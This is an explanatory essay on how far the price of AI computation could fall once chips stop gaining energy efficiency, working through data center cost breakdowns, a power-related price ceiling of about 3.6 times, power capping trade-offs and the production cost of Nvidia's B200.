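# How far computing prices could fall after chips stop becoming more energy-efficient

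## What makes up the price of computation, and why look beyond energy efficiency?

Training and running AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a recent leading language model takes around 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Chips and computing time are the largest expense at the AI companies with a known spending breakdown, making up 54% to 62% of the total, according to figures in *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI hardware.

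For decades, the cost of an operation has fallen and the work chips do per joule of electricity has risen greatly. But energy efficiency has physical limits. Whether computing stops getting cheaper when chips reach those limits depends on what else goes into the price.

### Chips, prices and the yearly bill

The chips that do this work are called accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, including the H100 from 2022 and the later Blackwell generation. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips as the B200 and B300, or as the GB200 and GB300 in racks that also hold its own CPUs. Google has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips. An accelerator's speed is measured in FLOP/s and depends on how many bits each number takes up. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the B300 at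 a theoretical peak of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for 1,100 watts. Real workloads run slower, partly because memory and network links can't deliver data fast enough. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives 20% to 70% of peak as a plausible range for training.

An accelerator's logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data and are the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's overview. Advanced packaging joins dies and memory into one module; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, calls its version CoWoS. A substrate, a board and final assembly complete the accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that four large designers spent roughly $53 billion on these components in 2025. The price of computation also includes network switches, host CPUs,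 storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land.

People quote the price of such a chip in three easily confused ways. The purchase price is what a buyer pays once, about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The rental price is what a cloud company charges by the hour, including its profit, which Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed to be 40%. The total cost of ownership is the owner's yearly cost for the chip and everything it needs, with purchases spread over their years of use.

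Multiplying a purchase price by a capital recovery factor gives the amount the owner must earn each year to repay it with interest. For an interest rate r and n years of use, the factor equals r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American data center full of GB200 racks, the factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. At 0.24, a $26,000 chip costs its owner $6,240 a year before electricity.

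In the model, servers, building, substations, cabling, land, electricity, water, maintenance, staff and taxes together cost $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts accounts for about 1,740 watts of that equipment, including itself, by the ratios that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's GB200 designs. It therefore costs about $14,800 a year, or $1.69 an hour. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the cost to an owner at $1.84 an hour for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300. These figures are close to the model's but not fully independent of it, because Epoch AI takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the Ibarra analysis.

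The purchase price of the chip leaves out much of the cost of computation. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically has a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion goes to things other than computing hardware.

### Where energy efficiency enters

What an owner gets for a dollar is the ratio of two yearly totals:

> FLOP per dollar = operations per year ÷ yearly cost of hardware, buildings, electricity and upkeep

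A chip's operations per year equal its peak FLOP/s, times the share of peak it achieves, times the 31.5 million seconds in a year. At the B300's 8-bit speed and the GB300's $2.36 an hour, a dollar buys 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations at full peak and 2.7 × 10¹⁸ at 40% of peak. At 40%, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, all at 8 bits, would cost about $36 million.

To see what efficiency does, turn the ratio over and split the cost in two. Let R be the chip's peak FLOP/s, u the share of peak achieved, T the seconds in a year, H the yearly cost of hardware and upkeep, and E the operations per joule. The chip draws R ÷ E watts. Let p be the yearly power-related cost of one watt at the chip: electricity, plus the buildings, substations and cooling whose size depends on the watts they serve. (One watt at the chip means about 2.44 watts for the facility at peak, on Epoch AI's ratios, and p has to cover them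 all.) Then:

> cost per FLOP = H ÷ (u × R × T) + p ÷ (u × T × E)

The right-hand term no longer contains R, and it is the only term that contains E. Doubling the operations per joule therefore halves the power-related cost of an operation but leaves its hardware cost unchanged. Even if the hardware were free, the owner would still pay the power-related cost, so cheap manufacturing alone can't push the price to zero. Hardware is currently much the larger cost, and Ostrovsky describes energy as small by comparison.

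Energy efficiency also affects the price of computation indirectly, in a way the formula doesn't show. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that from 2007 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs grew by 68.7% a year, while their rated power grew by only 8.6%. Most of the extra speed came from using less energy per operation. If E stops improving, a designer who wants twice the speed from a chip must supply twice the power and remove twice the heat. Hardware would then have to get cheaper mostly through lower costs for the silicon, memory and assembly needed for a given speed, because heat would limit how much faster the same module could run.

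### How fast the price has fallen

Epoch AI finds that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of purchased AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

For this measure, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ per dollar. Running 8-bit numbers at twice the speed of 16-bit ones doesn't raise a chip's score, because the product is the same. Epoch AI then adds up the scores of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by the money spent on them. The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The price covers only the card or module, not the server, building or electricity.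 For Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, the price is what they pay their manufacturing partners, which makes their chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's.

The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. In the third quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 accounted for about 71% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for about 79%, and a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100. The 49% figure is therefore based on twelve quarters that include one major change of chip generation, which seems a weak basis for a forecast. The longer record points the same way, though, since a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work.

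Growth in peak speed can overstate or understate progress on actual workloads. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a dollar's worth of chip can move data, rose by only 5.6% a year for Nvidia's best GPUs, so work limited by memory bandwidth has become cheaper far more slowly than FLOPs have. On the other hand, a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

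### Two trends with the same causes

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a doubling every two years. (Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year; the two-year figure matches the 40% rate.) As a result, chips' power draw per dollar of purchase price has stayed roughly flat.

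Estimates of how much factors other than energy efficiency have contributed depend on the data. Dividing one trend by the other (1.49 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.06) would suggest that they contributed about 6% a year, and that prices would fall slowly without efficiency gains. But Epoch AI's 2023 study followed machine-learning chips at a fixed 32 bits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues followed Nvidia's best GPU of each year at 16 bits. Dividing the growth in those GPUs' speed by the growth in their launch price gives a third pair of numbers.

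| Chips | Operations per dollar, yearly growth | Operations per joule, yearly growth | What is left after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning chips, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 39% | 26% | +10% |
| Nvidia's best data-center GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 37% | 55% | −12% |
| Chips bought 2023–2025 (dollars); leading chips to 2024, 16-bit (joules) | 49% | 40% | +6% |

A remainder that runs from plus 10% to minus 12% is not a very useful measure. A more basic problem is that the two trends share causes. A smaller transistor takes up less silicon and needs less energy to switch. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* credits rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialized design with both lowering the cost per FLOP and raising energy efficiency. Lower precision also improved both. Moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic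 to 16-bit on dedicated circuits made the same chip about eight times faster on average, so the buyer got more operations for the same dollars and the same rated watts. The bit-width measure strips most of this gain out of the 49%, while the 55% for Nvidia's GPUs includes it. Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains from precision are now gone, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

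Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, also improves both output per megawatt and output per dollar. The cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack on one older language model, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own measurements of Blackwell. At moderate response speeds, Rubin produced nearly twice the output per megawatt, and each unit of output cost about a third less than on a GB200. The gain per dollar is smaller because a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour. The comparison's headline gains, 5.4 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar, are for very fast responses, at which the older racks barely function.

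If energy efficiency stalls because transistors have stopped shrinking, part of the fall in hardware prices will stall too, so we can't forecast prices by simply subtracting a fixed amount from the past trend of 49% a year. But a cut in a seller's profit would lower the price without changing energy use, and the past trend doesn't show how large such a cut could be. To find out, we have to look at each cost directly.

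### Why efficiency may stop improving

Every operation in a conventional chip charges transistors and the wires between them, then loses nearly all of that energy as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how small these losses could become by sampling from plausible ranges for the energy of a reliable transistor switch, the number of switches per operation, the length and capacitance of the wires, and the voltage. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100. The uncertainty is wide, and they summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency rose 40% a year from the H100's release, chips would reach the limit between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. Progress may already be slower: at 8 bits the B300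 does about 4.1 × 10¹² operations per joule against the H100's 2.8 × 10¹², a gain of roughly 13% a year over three years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, only seven times below the H100's 16-bit level. That minimum can't apply to 4-bit operations, since the B300 already needs only about 80 femtojoules for each one. Other kinds of hardware might go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about four more orders of magnitude between the limit for conventional chips and Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. Reversible circuits that recover their energy could possibly go beyond that, though Ho and colleagues consider them very challenging to build.

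### Holding FLOP per joule fixed

If operations per joule stopped improving at today's level, how much further could the price of an operation fall? The B300 is a reasonable marker of that level. It performs about 4 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule counting only the chip's power, or 1.7 × 10¹² including power for the rest of the data center.

Energy efficiency would probably plateau later and at a higher level than today's. Assuming that it stops improving now allows the estimate to use known prices, and may not distort the answer much. If watts per dollar of chips stay as flat as they have been, the ratio of hardware costs to power costs will be about the same at a later plateau as it is today, and that ratio determines how many times cheaper computing can still get.

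With E fixed and chips equally busy, the power-related cost of an operation falls only if electricity, buildings or cooling become cheaper. The hardware cost can change even when E doesn't, because it depends on what the chip costs to make, how much profit its sellers earn and how many years it stays in use.

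## How large is the energy bill, and what ceiling does it set?

Electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of a large new AI data center. The buildings, substations and cooling that deliver the power and remove the heat account for about another 21%. Together, these power-related costs, about 28% of the total, limit how far cheaper chips can lower computing prices.

### A one-gigawatt data center, line by line

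The one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's cost model costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Amelia Michael's earlier model, which Epoch AI updated, came to $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site full of H100 servers.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the site takes $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the yearly cost. The other large items follow from these totals and the two capital recovery factors. Let x be the price of servers and networks and y the price of everything else that the owner buys up front, both in billions of dollars:

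> x + y = 38
>
> 0.24x + 0.13y = 8.5 − 0.9 = 7.6

The solution is x ≈ 24.2 and y ≈ 13.8. Epoch AI rounds all the inputs, so y could be off by two or three billion. Epoch AI separately estimates that things other than computing hardware cost $14 billion per gigawatt of *server* power. On the basis used here, that is $12.3 billion, which is reasonably close to 13.8.

| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
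|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networks | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Buildings, cooling, substations, external cabling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes, water | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | 100% |

The number of servers follows from the power each rack draws. Epoch AI counts all the non-server costs in SemiAnalysis's cluster estimate as networking. The annual cost of the servers depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. With a three-year life, the whole site would cost about $13 billion a year.

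Epoch AI estimates building costs by averaging construction costs across the main American markets, using an index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, and adding 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. Owners must size the buildings for the worst hour of the year, when Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility needs 1.4 watts for each watt of computing equipment. Over a year, that ratio averages 1.14, and the equipment draws an average of 71% of its rated power. So for each gigawatt of computing equipment, the owner pays for 1.4 gigawatts of grid connection and cooling but uses about 0.81 gigawatts on average.

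The electricity bill is a simple product:

> 1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

The price of 8.34 cents is an average of state industrial electricity prices in 2024, weighted by the number of data center projects in each state. The $0.3 billion for upkeep is the $0.9 billion minus electricity, and it includes no sales tax because most states exempt data center equipment.

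### Other estimates of the same bill

Published costs per gigawatt are hard to compare because sources differ in which equipment's power they count. Epoch AI's $38 billion is per gigawatt of computing equipment. Dividing it by the peak overhead of 1.4 gives $27 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Epoch AI's better-known figure of $44 billion is per gigawatt of servers alone, excluding switches and management computers. Dividing that by 1.14, the watts of computing equipment per watt of servers, gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

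*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) priced a 200-megawatt campus with GB300 racks at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The whole campus therefore costs $41 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $49 billion per gigawatt of power for the computing equipment.

In October 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that a site full of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks would cost $39.5 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Of that, the racks cost $26.8 billion, land and buildings $4.5 billion, power equipment $3.2 billion, cooling $1.8 billion, and other mechanical and electrical systems $3.2 billion.

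The table gives all three estimates per gigawatt of computing equipment. The yearly shares all use Epoch AI's recovery factors, electricity price, utilization and upkeep, but each source's own overhead for cooling and losses.

| | Epoch AI (GB200) | Van Nieuwerburgh (GB300) | Bernstein (Vera Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, up front | $24 billion | $34 billion | $31 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment, up front | $14 billion | $16 billion | $15 billion |
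| Buildings and power equipment, share of up-front cost | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Electricity, share of yearly cost | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| All power-related costs, share of yearly cost | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The estimates are fairly close for the buildings and differ more for the hardware. Some of the hardware gap comes from real differences between chip generations, and some comes from volatile component prices. Bernstein put the same Vera Rubin site at $47.3 billion in June, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Within four months it cut that figure by $7.8 billion, largely because it lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage.

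Buildings make up a much larger share of up-front spending than of yearly cost, because a dollar spent on them costs the owner 13 cents a year, compared with 24 cents for servers. The gap between the two shares was wider in Bernstein's 2025 analysis. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein assigned $3.4 million per GB200 rack to computing hardware and $2.5 million to physical infrastructure. Infrastructure was therefore 42% of the purchase, but would be 28% of the yearly capital cost at Epoch AI's recovery factors. Up-front spending doesn't include electricity.

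Yearly figures can mislead too. Bernstein spreads the whole $39.5 billion evenly over six years to get $6.6 billion of depreciation a year. This assumes buildings last no longer than chips, and it leaves out interest. Using Epoch AI's recovery factors, the same spending comes to $8.1 billion a year.

Bernstein also gives a higher estimate of the electricity bill, $1.3 billion a year, which assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that draws its full gigawatt all year. Electricity would still be only about 14% of the yearly cost of the Vera Rubin site. This is probably a fair upper estimate for an American site at present, since few sites run at full power all year.

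### Deriving the ceiling

If energy efficiency is fixed and the chips stay equally busy, a site with a given power supply performs the same number of operations each year whatever its chips cost. FLOP per dollar can therefore rise only by the same factor as the site's total yearly cost falls.

If everything except electricity became free, the bill would fall from $8.5 billion to $0.59 billion, and a dollar would buy about 14 times as much computation. But that would require free buildings, substations and cooling as well as free chips. If those keep their present cost, the bill can't go below $2.39 billion:

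> ceiling = 8.5 ÷ (0.59 + 1.80) ≈ 3.6

This number is much more useful for working out what cheaper chips could do. In the earlier cost formula, the power-related cost p is about $4.20 a year for each watt at the chip, including $1.03 for electricity.

The ceiling depends on what counts as power-related. If upkeep can't get cheaper either, the ceiling drops to 3.1. Racks also contain their own power supplies and cooling, about 2% of the price of a GB200 rack by Bernstein's estimates, and counting those instead of upkeep gives 3.4. Land and building shells depend less directly on watts than transformers and chillers do. Counting only the mechanical and electrical part of the facility, about 65% of it by Bernstein's October split, would raise the ceiling to 4.9. Without any of these changes, the other hardware estimates in the table would give a ceiling a little over 4, because more expensive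 hardware leaves more to save.

A range of 3 to 5 therefore seems reasonable, with 3.6 as a central figure. It applies beyond Nvidia's chips, since Google's hardware costs nearly the same per watt. Bernstein estimates that a system of Google's TPU v7 chips costs $2.7 million and draws 80 kilowatts, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack costs $7.5 million and draws 220. A gigawatt site would need about 9,800 of the Google systems, at $26.3 billion, or 3,600 of Nvidia's, at $26.8 billion.

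Savings on hardware also run into diminishing returns well before the ceiling. Let s be the power-related share of the bill, about 0.28, and suppose that all other costs fall by a factor of k. Then:

> gain in FLOP per dollar = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Halving the other costs gives a gain of 1.6 times, making them five times cheaper gives 2.4, and making them ten times cheaper gives 2.8. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few-fold reduction in hardware costs, and after that the buildings become the main expense.

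### What would move the ceiling

Electricity prices and construction costs can both change. The table compares today's yearly bill of $8.5 billion with what an owner would still pay after various changes if the chips and upkeep were free.

| Change | Electricity per year | Facility per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.59 billion | $1.80 billion | 3.6 |
| Electricity at half the price | $0.30 billion | $1.80 billion | 4.1 |
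| Electricity at double the price | $1.18 billion | $1.80 billion | 2.9 |
| On-site gas generation | $0.28 billion | $2.16 billion | 3.5 |
| Construction 40% cheaper | $0.59 billion | $1.08 billion | 5.1 |
| Construction 40% cheaper, electricity a third cheaper | $0.39 billion | $1.08 billion | 5.8 |
| Equipment's power draw perfectly steady | $0.59 billion | $1.28 billion | 4.5 |

Electricity matters less here than public discussion of data centers might suggest. Even free electricity would raise the ceiling only to 4.7, because the buildings cost three times as much per year. (If the buildings were free as well as the chips, halving the electricity price would double the ceiling from 14 to 29, and doubling the price would cut it to 7.)

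Electricity prices have mostly risen recently. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributes up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, while some industry observers blame flawed demand forecasts by the grid operator. If the model's electricity price also rose by 76%, it would reach 14.7 cents, close to Bernstein's assumption, and the ceiling would be 3.0. Industrial customers also pay for delivery, so their bills should rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. American electricity prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation since the early 2000s, so there is little reason to expect the price to halve or double.

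On-site generation barely changes the ceiling under plausible assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that all power comes from the grid, and expects on-site generation to increase facility costs. In the table, gas turbines to cover the full peak of 1.4 gigawatts cost $2 million per megawatt, close to the amount for generators and turbines in Bernstein's 2025 breakdown. Fuel and upkeep cost an illustrative 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At these prices, the turbines' yearly cost of $0.36 billion roughly cancels the saving on grid power. If fuel were as expensive as grid power, the ceiling would be 3.1. Spare turbines for breakdowns would lower it a bit further.

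Companies build their own plants mainly to get power sooner. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. But the consultancy CRA reports in *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) that the wait for new turbines is now several years. CRA also thinks that generating capacity and energy may be relatively inexpensive compared with the data center itself, which costs about $12 million per megawatt. Gas may not be the cheapest choice. *Energy Solutions for Data Center* compared wind, solar, solar with batteries, nuclear and gas for Meta's expected needs through 2030, and found solar with batteries the cheapest.

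Cheaper construction would raise the ceiling more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, and that industrial electricity costs 6 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Applying these ratios to Epoch AI's site raises the ceiling to 5.8. This shows that construction can cost less than it does in America today, although an American builder can't simply adopt Chinese wages and construction times. Cheaper buildings abroad may also come with other expenses. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site would have about the same total cost in the UAE and the United States, because America's higher building costs offset its cheaper energy and other advantages.

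Owners can also fit more chips behind the same substation. The equipment at Epoch AI's site draws 71% of its rated power on average, so the power and cooling systems usually have spare capacity. Large cloud companies already supply less than their equipment's combined power rating and slow the chips during rare peaks, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). If the draw were perfectly steady, the facility cost per chip could fall by 29%, and the ceiling would rise to 4.5. Actual workloads are uneven, so 29% is an upper bound on the savings, and companies that already pack their sites tightly have made some of those savings.

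### Trading chips for power

An owner can get more operations per joule from an existing chip by running it more slowly, though the derivation so far has treated that figure as fixed. A slower chip does less work per year, so the owner needs more chips for the same output. This is a poor trade while chips are expensive, but it improves as they get cheaper, so cheap chips could raise energy efficiency somewhat above its plateau.

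The energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage. As *GreenLLM* (2025) explains, a chip's power is proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f the clock frequency. The voltage a chip needs rises roughly in proportion to frequency, so power rises roughly with f³. Operations per second rise only in proportion to f, so the energy per operation is roughly proportional to f². Under this idealized rule, running the clock 25% slower would cut the energy per operation by 44%.

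Actual chips save far less, because leakage and memory use power at any clock speed. *GreenLLM* measured an A100, Nvidia's flagship data-center GPU before the H100, running a language model with 14 billion parameters. When processing prompts, the chip used the least energy at 0.95 to 1.05 gigahertz, compared with a maximum speed of 1.41. Below that range, energy use rose because the chip drew this constant power for longer to do the same work.

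The position of that minimum allows a rough estimate of the possible saving. Let x be the clock speed as a fraction of the maximum, and a the share of full-speed power that follows the cube rule, with the rest constant. Relative to full speed:

> energy per operation = (1 − a) ÷ x + a × x²

This is lowest where x³ = (1 − a) ÷ 2a. If the minimum is at 67% to 74% of full speed, a is between 0.55 and 0.62, and the chip does 10% to 18% more operations per joule there than at full speed.

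Measurements on the H100 give a similar result. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested the chip on 64-bit matrix multiplication with its power capped at levels from 200 to 700 watts. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts added only about 10% to performance. At 500 watts, the chip therefore does 83% as much work (1 ÷ 1.1²) as at 700 watts on 71% of the power, which gives 16% more operations per joule.

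A power cap would make computing 11% more expensive at Epoch AI's site, where hardware and upkeep cost $6.11 billion a year and power-related costs are $2.39 billion. This assumes that the site's chips respond to a cap as the H100 does, that the owner builds a smaller facility to match the lower draw, and that the power draw of the rest of each server scales down with the GPU's. At the lower setting, the annual bill is 6.11 + 0.71 × 2.39 = $7.8 billion for 83% of the work, so the original amount of work would cost $9.5 billion. Repeating the calculation with cheaper hardware gives the following gains in FLOP per dollar.

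| Cost of hardware and upkeep | Full power | Power capped at 5/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 times cheaper | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 times cheaper | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Free | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Running chips more slowly breaks even once hardware prices fall to about a quarter of today's, when a dollar already buys more than twice as much computation as it does now. If hardware were free, running them more slowly would raise the ceiling slightly, from 3.6 to 4.1 times today's computation per dollar.

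The 16% improvement depends on the assumption about the rest of the server. In a GB200 system, the GPUs use 57% of the power that goes to computing equipment, and CPUs, switches and other parts use the remainder. If those parts kept drawing the same power while the GPUs slowed down, the improvement would disappear. To keep it, designers would have to provide fewer CPUs and switches per GPU.

Limiting the clock directly might save somewhat more energy than capping power. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) compared the two methods on several generations of Nvidia GPUs, using a stress test that pushes them to their power limits. Lowering the clock consistently gave the best peak efficiency.

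Some work hardly slows down at a lower clock speed. When a language model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* notes that an operator can lower the clock speed of these units while the memory keeps running at its rated speed. A power cap may do nothing here, because the chip already draws less than the cap allows. Lowering the clock speed for such work is worthwhile even at today's chip prices, though the savings are modest. Cutting power by 20% with no loss of output would lower the electricity bill by 1.4% of the site's yearly cost, or save nearly 6% of that cost if the owner could also build a smaller facility.

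All these measurements come from chips that Nvidia designed for high speed when silicon and memory were expensive. If both became very cheap, designers could spread the same work over many more transistors at a lower voltage, and might get well beyond 16%. The U-shaped energy curve suggests that they would also have to reduce leakage and the power that memory draws constantly, or the extra chips would waste much of the energy saved by the lower voltage.

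When power is scarce, running chips slowly can become worthwhile sooner. In a finished building with plenty of power, capping the power of today's chips makes each operation about 19% more expensive, because the owner saves only on electricity. But an owner who can't get a larger grid connection could use the cap to run 40% more chips on the same gigawatt. This would add about $2.4 billion a year to the owner's total costs and yield 16% more computation. The extra operations would cost about 1.8 times today's average, which some companies may accept if they would otherwise wait years for more power.

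## What does an accelerator cost to make, and which parts could get cheaper?

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The logic dies account for only a seventh of the production cost. Hardware must get much cheaper for computing prices to approach the ceiling of about 3.6, and reducing production costs is one way to do this.

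### The parts of a B200

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are private, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value. For die yield, the share of dies that work, the distribution is a triangle that peaks at 60% and falls to zero at 40% and 70%. The price of memory also has a triangular distribution, from $14 to $17 per gigabyte with a peak at $15. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every input, adds up the cost of one chip, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the uncertainty in the cost,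 which Live in the Future, a technology website, quotes as $5,700 to $7,300.

Epoch AI estimates the packaging cost from TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. It assigns 70% to 85% of that revenue to CoWoS, estimates Nvidia's share, and divides by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips it expects Nvidia to ship. Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity, but its packages are large and complex, so Epoch AI allows Nvidia's share of revenue to be up to 1.3 times its share of capacity. The result of $1,100 per chip seems plausible. Epoch AI's later database of chip components lists Blackwell's type of packaging at $17,000 per wafer, which would mean about 15 good packages per wafer.

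The cost of failed packages is the least certain item. When a package fails its final tests, nobody can recover the dies and memory inside it, so each good package has to pay for some bad ones. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. Each contains about $3,800 of dies and memory, and a loss of $1,000 per good chip corresponds to a yield of 79%:

> 3,800 ÷ 0.79 − 3,800 ≈ 1,000

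Epoch AI estimates this loss at $420 to $1,700. Packaging yields were low early in Blackwell's production and have improved since, so it may now be toward the lower end.

The $6,400 is what Nvidia pays, so it includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers. It leaves out Nvidia's profit, research and software, as well as the server, network and building around the chip.

### From a wafer to a working die

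TSMC prints many copies of a die onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and charges for the whole wafer. Epoch AI assumes a price of $17,000 per wafer for the process Nvidia uses for the B200. The cost of a working die depends on how many dies fit on the wafer and how many have no fatal defect.

A common approximation, which *SIAM* (2021) uses to estimate chip costs, gives the number of dies of area A on a wafer of diameter D:

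> dies per wafer = πD × (D ÷ 4A − 1 ÷ √(2A))

The first term is the wafer's area divided by a die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the B200's dies of about 800 mm², the formula gives 88 − 24 = 64. Each die therefore costs $266 before testing. At a yield of 60%, a working die costs $443 and a pair costs $885, close to Epoch AI's $900. The pair would cost $1,330 at a yield of 40% and $760 at 70%.

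The wafer costs 24 cents per square millimeter, but edge losses and defects raise the cost of a working die to 55 cents per square millimeter.

Large dies suffer more from defects because each has more area for a defect to land on. If fatal defects fall at random with an average density d, the share of dies without any is:

> yield = e^(−d × A)

A 60% yield at 800 mm² corresponds to 0.064 fatal defects per square centimeter, or about one for every two dies. Defects actually tend to cluster, which concentrates the damage in fewer dies. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) and *Floorplet* (2023), two tools for designing chips from several dies, therefore use a formula with an extra parameter α for clustering:

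> yield = (1 + d × A ÷ α)^(−α)

The choice of formula makes little difference here. If an 800 mm² die yields 60%, a die half that size would yield 77% under either formula, taking α = 3 as an example of moderate clustering.

### More arithmetic from the same silicon

A chip could also become cheaper per operation by doing more work on each square millimeter. Energy efficiency limits how far this can go:

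> FLOP/s per mm² = watts per mm² × FLOP per joule

For any chip, operations per second per square millimeter equal watts per square millimeter times operations per joule, because a watt is one joule per second. The B300 has two dies of about the same size as the B200's and is rated at 1,100 watts, so it uses about 0.69 watts per square millimeter of logic. (This slightly overstates the heat in the logic dies, since the memory uses some of the power.) Multiplying by 4.1 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule gives 2.8 × 10¹² operations per second per square millimeter.

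At fixed energy efficiency, a chip that runs twice as fast produces twice as much heat. Shrinking the transistors doesn't change this, because twice as many transistors produce twice the heat if each uses as much energy as before and is equally busy. The silicon cost of an operation can then fall only if silicon gets cheaper per square millimeter, designers find ways to remove more heat from each square millimeter, or owners use the chip for longer.

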